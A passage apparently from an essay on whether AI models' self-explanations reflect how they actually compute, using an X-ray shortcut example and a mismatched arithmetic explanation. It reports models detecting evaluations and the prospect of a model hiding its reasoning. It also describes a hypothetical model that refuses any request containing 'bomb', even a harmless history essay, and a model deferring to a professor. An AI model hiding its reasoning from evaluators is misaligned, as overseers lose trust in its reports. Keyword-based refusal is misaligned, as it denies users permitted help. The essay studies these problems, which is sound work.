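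Training the behaviour made the stated rule constrain the model's later responses. This answers one objection to justifications that ignore how a system works, namely that they do not constrain what the system does next. But the explanation became accurate because the model changed, so it would be a poor guide to how the model behaved before training.

### Behaviour, mechanism and good reasons

A prediction reward depends on the model's outputs for the inputs researchers test. Suppose that the ward code and the lungs point to the same diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 X-rays, and that the system uses only the code. An explanation that cites the lungs leads to correct predictions in 950 cases, and one that cites the code in all 1,000. The faithful explanation scores only 5 percentage points higher, a difference that a noisy simulator could easily hide. If the researchers edit the images so that the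 code and the lungs always disagree, the difference grows to 100 points, but they must already suspect the code to make these edits.

Someone could predict a model's output on every possible input and still not know how the model computes it. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 lets a reader predict its answers to sums, as long as it adds correctly, but the network uses a different method. This may not matter to someone contesting a loan decision, who needs to know what would change the result. It matters more when a model could behave differently outside the test. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models had detected the evaluation, and they leave open whether explanations would remain as informative if a model had an incentive to hide its reasoning.

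The reward also does not measure whether the model's reasons are good. Hase and Potts say that a model may keep deferring to the professor after training, as long as its chain of thought reveals this. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". Stating this rule would earn the model the highest possible reward, because anyone could then predict every refusal, including the refusal to help a student with an essay on the history of the atomic bomb.
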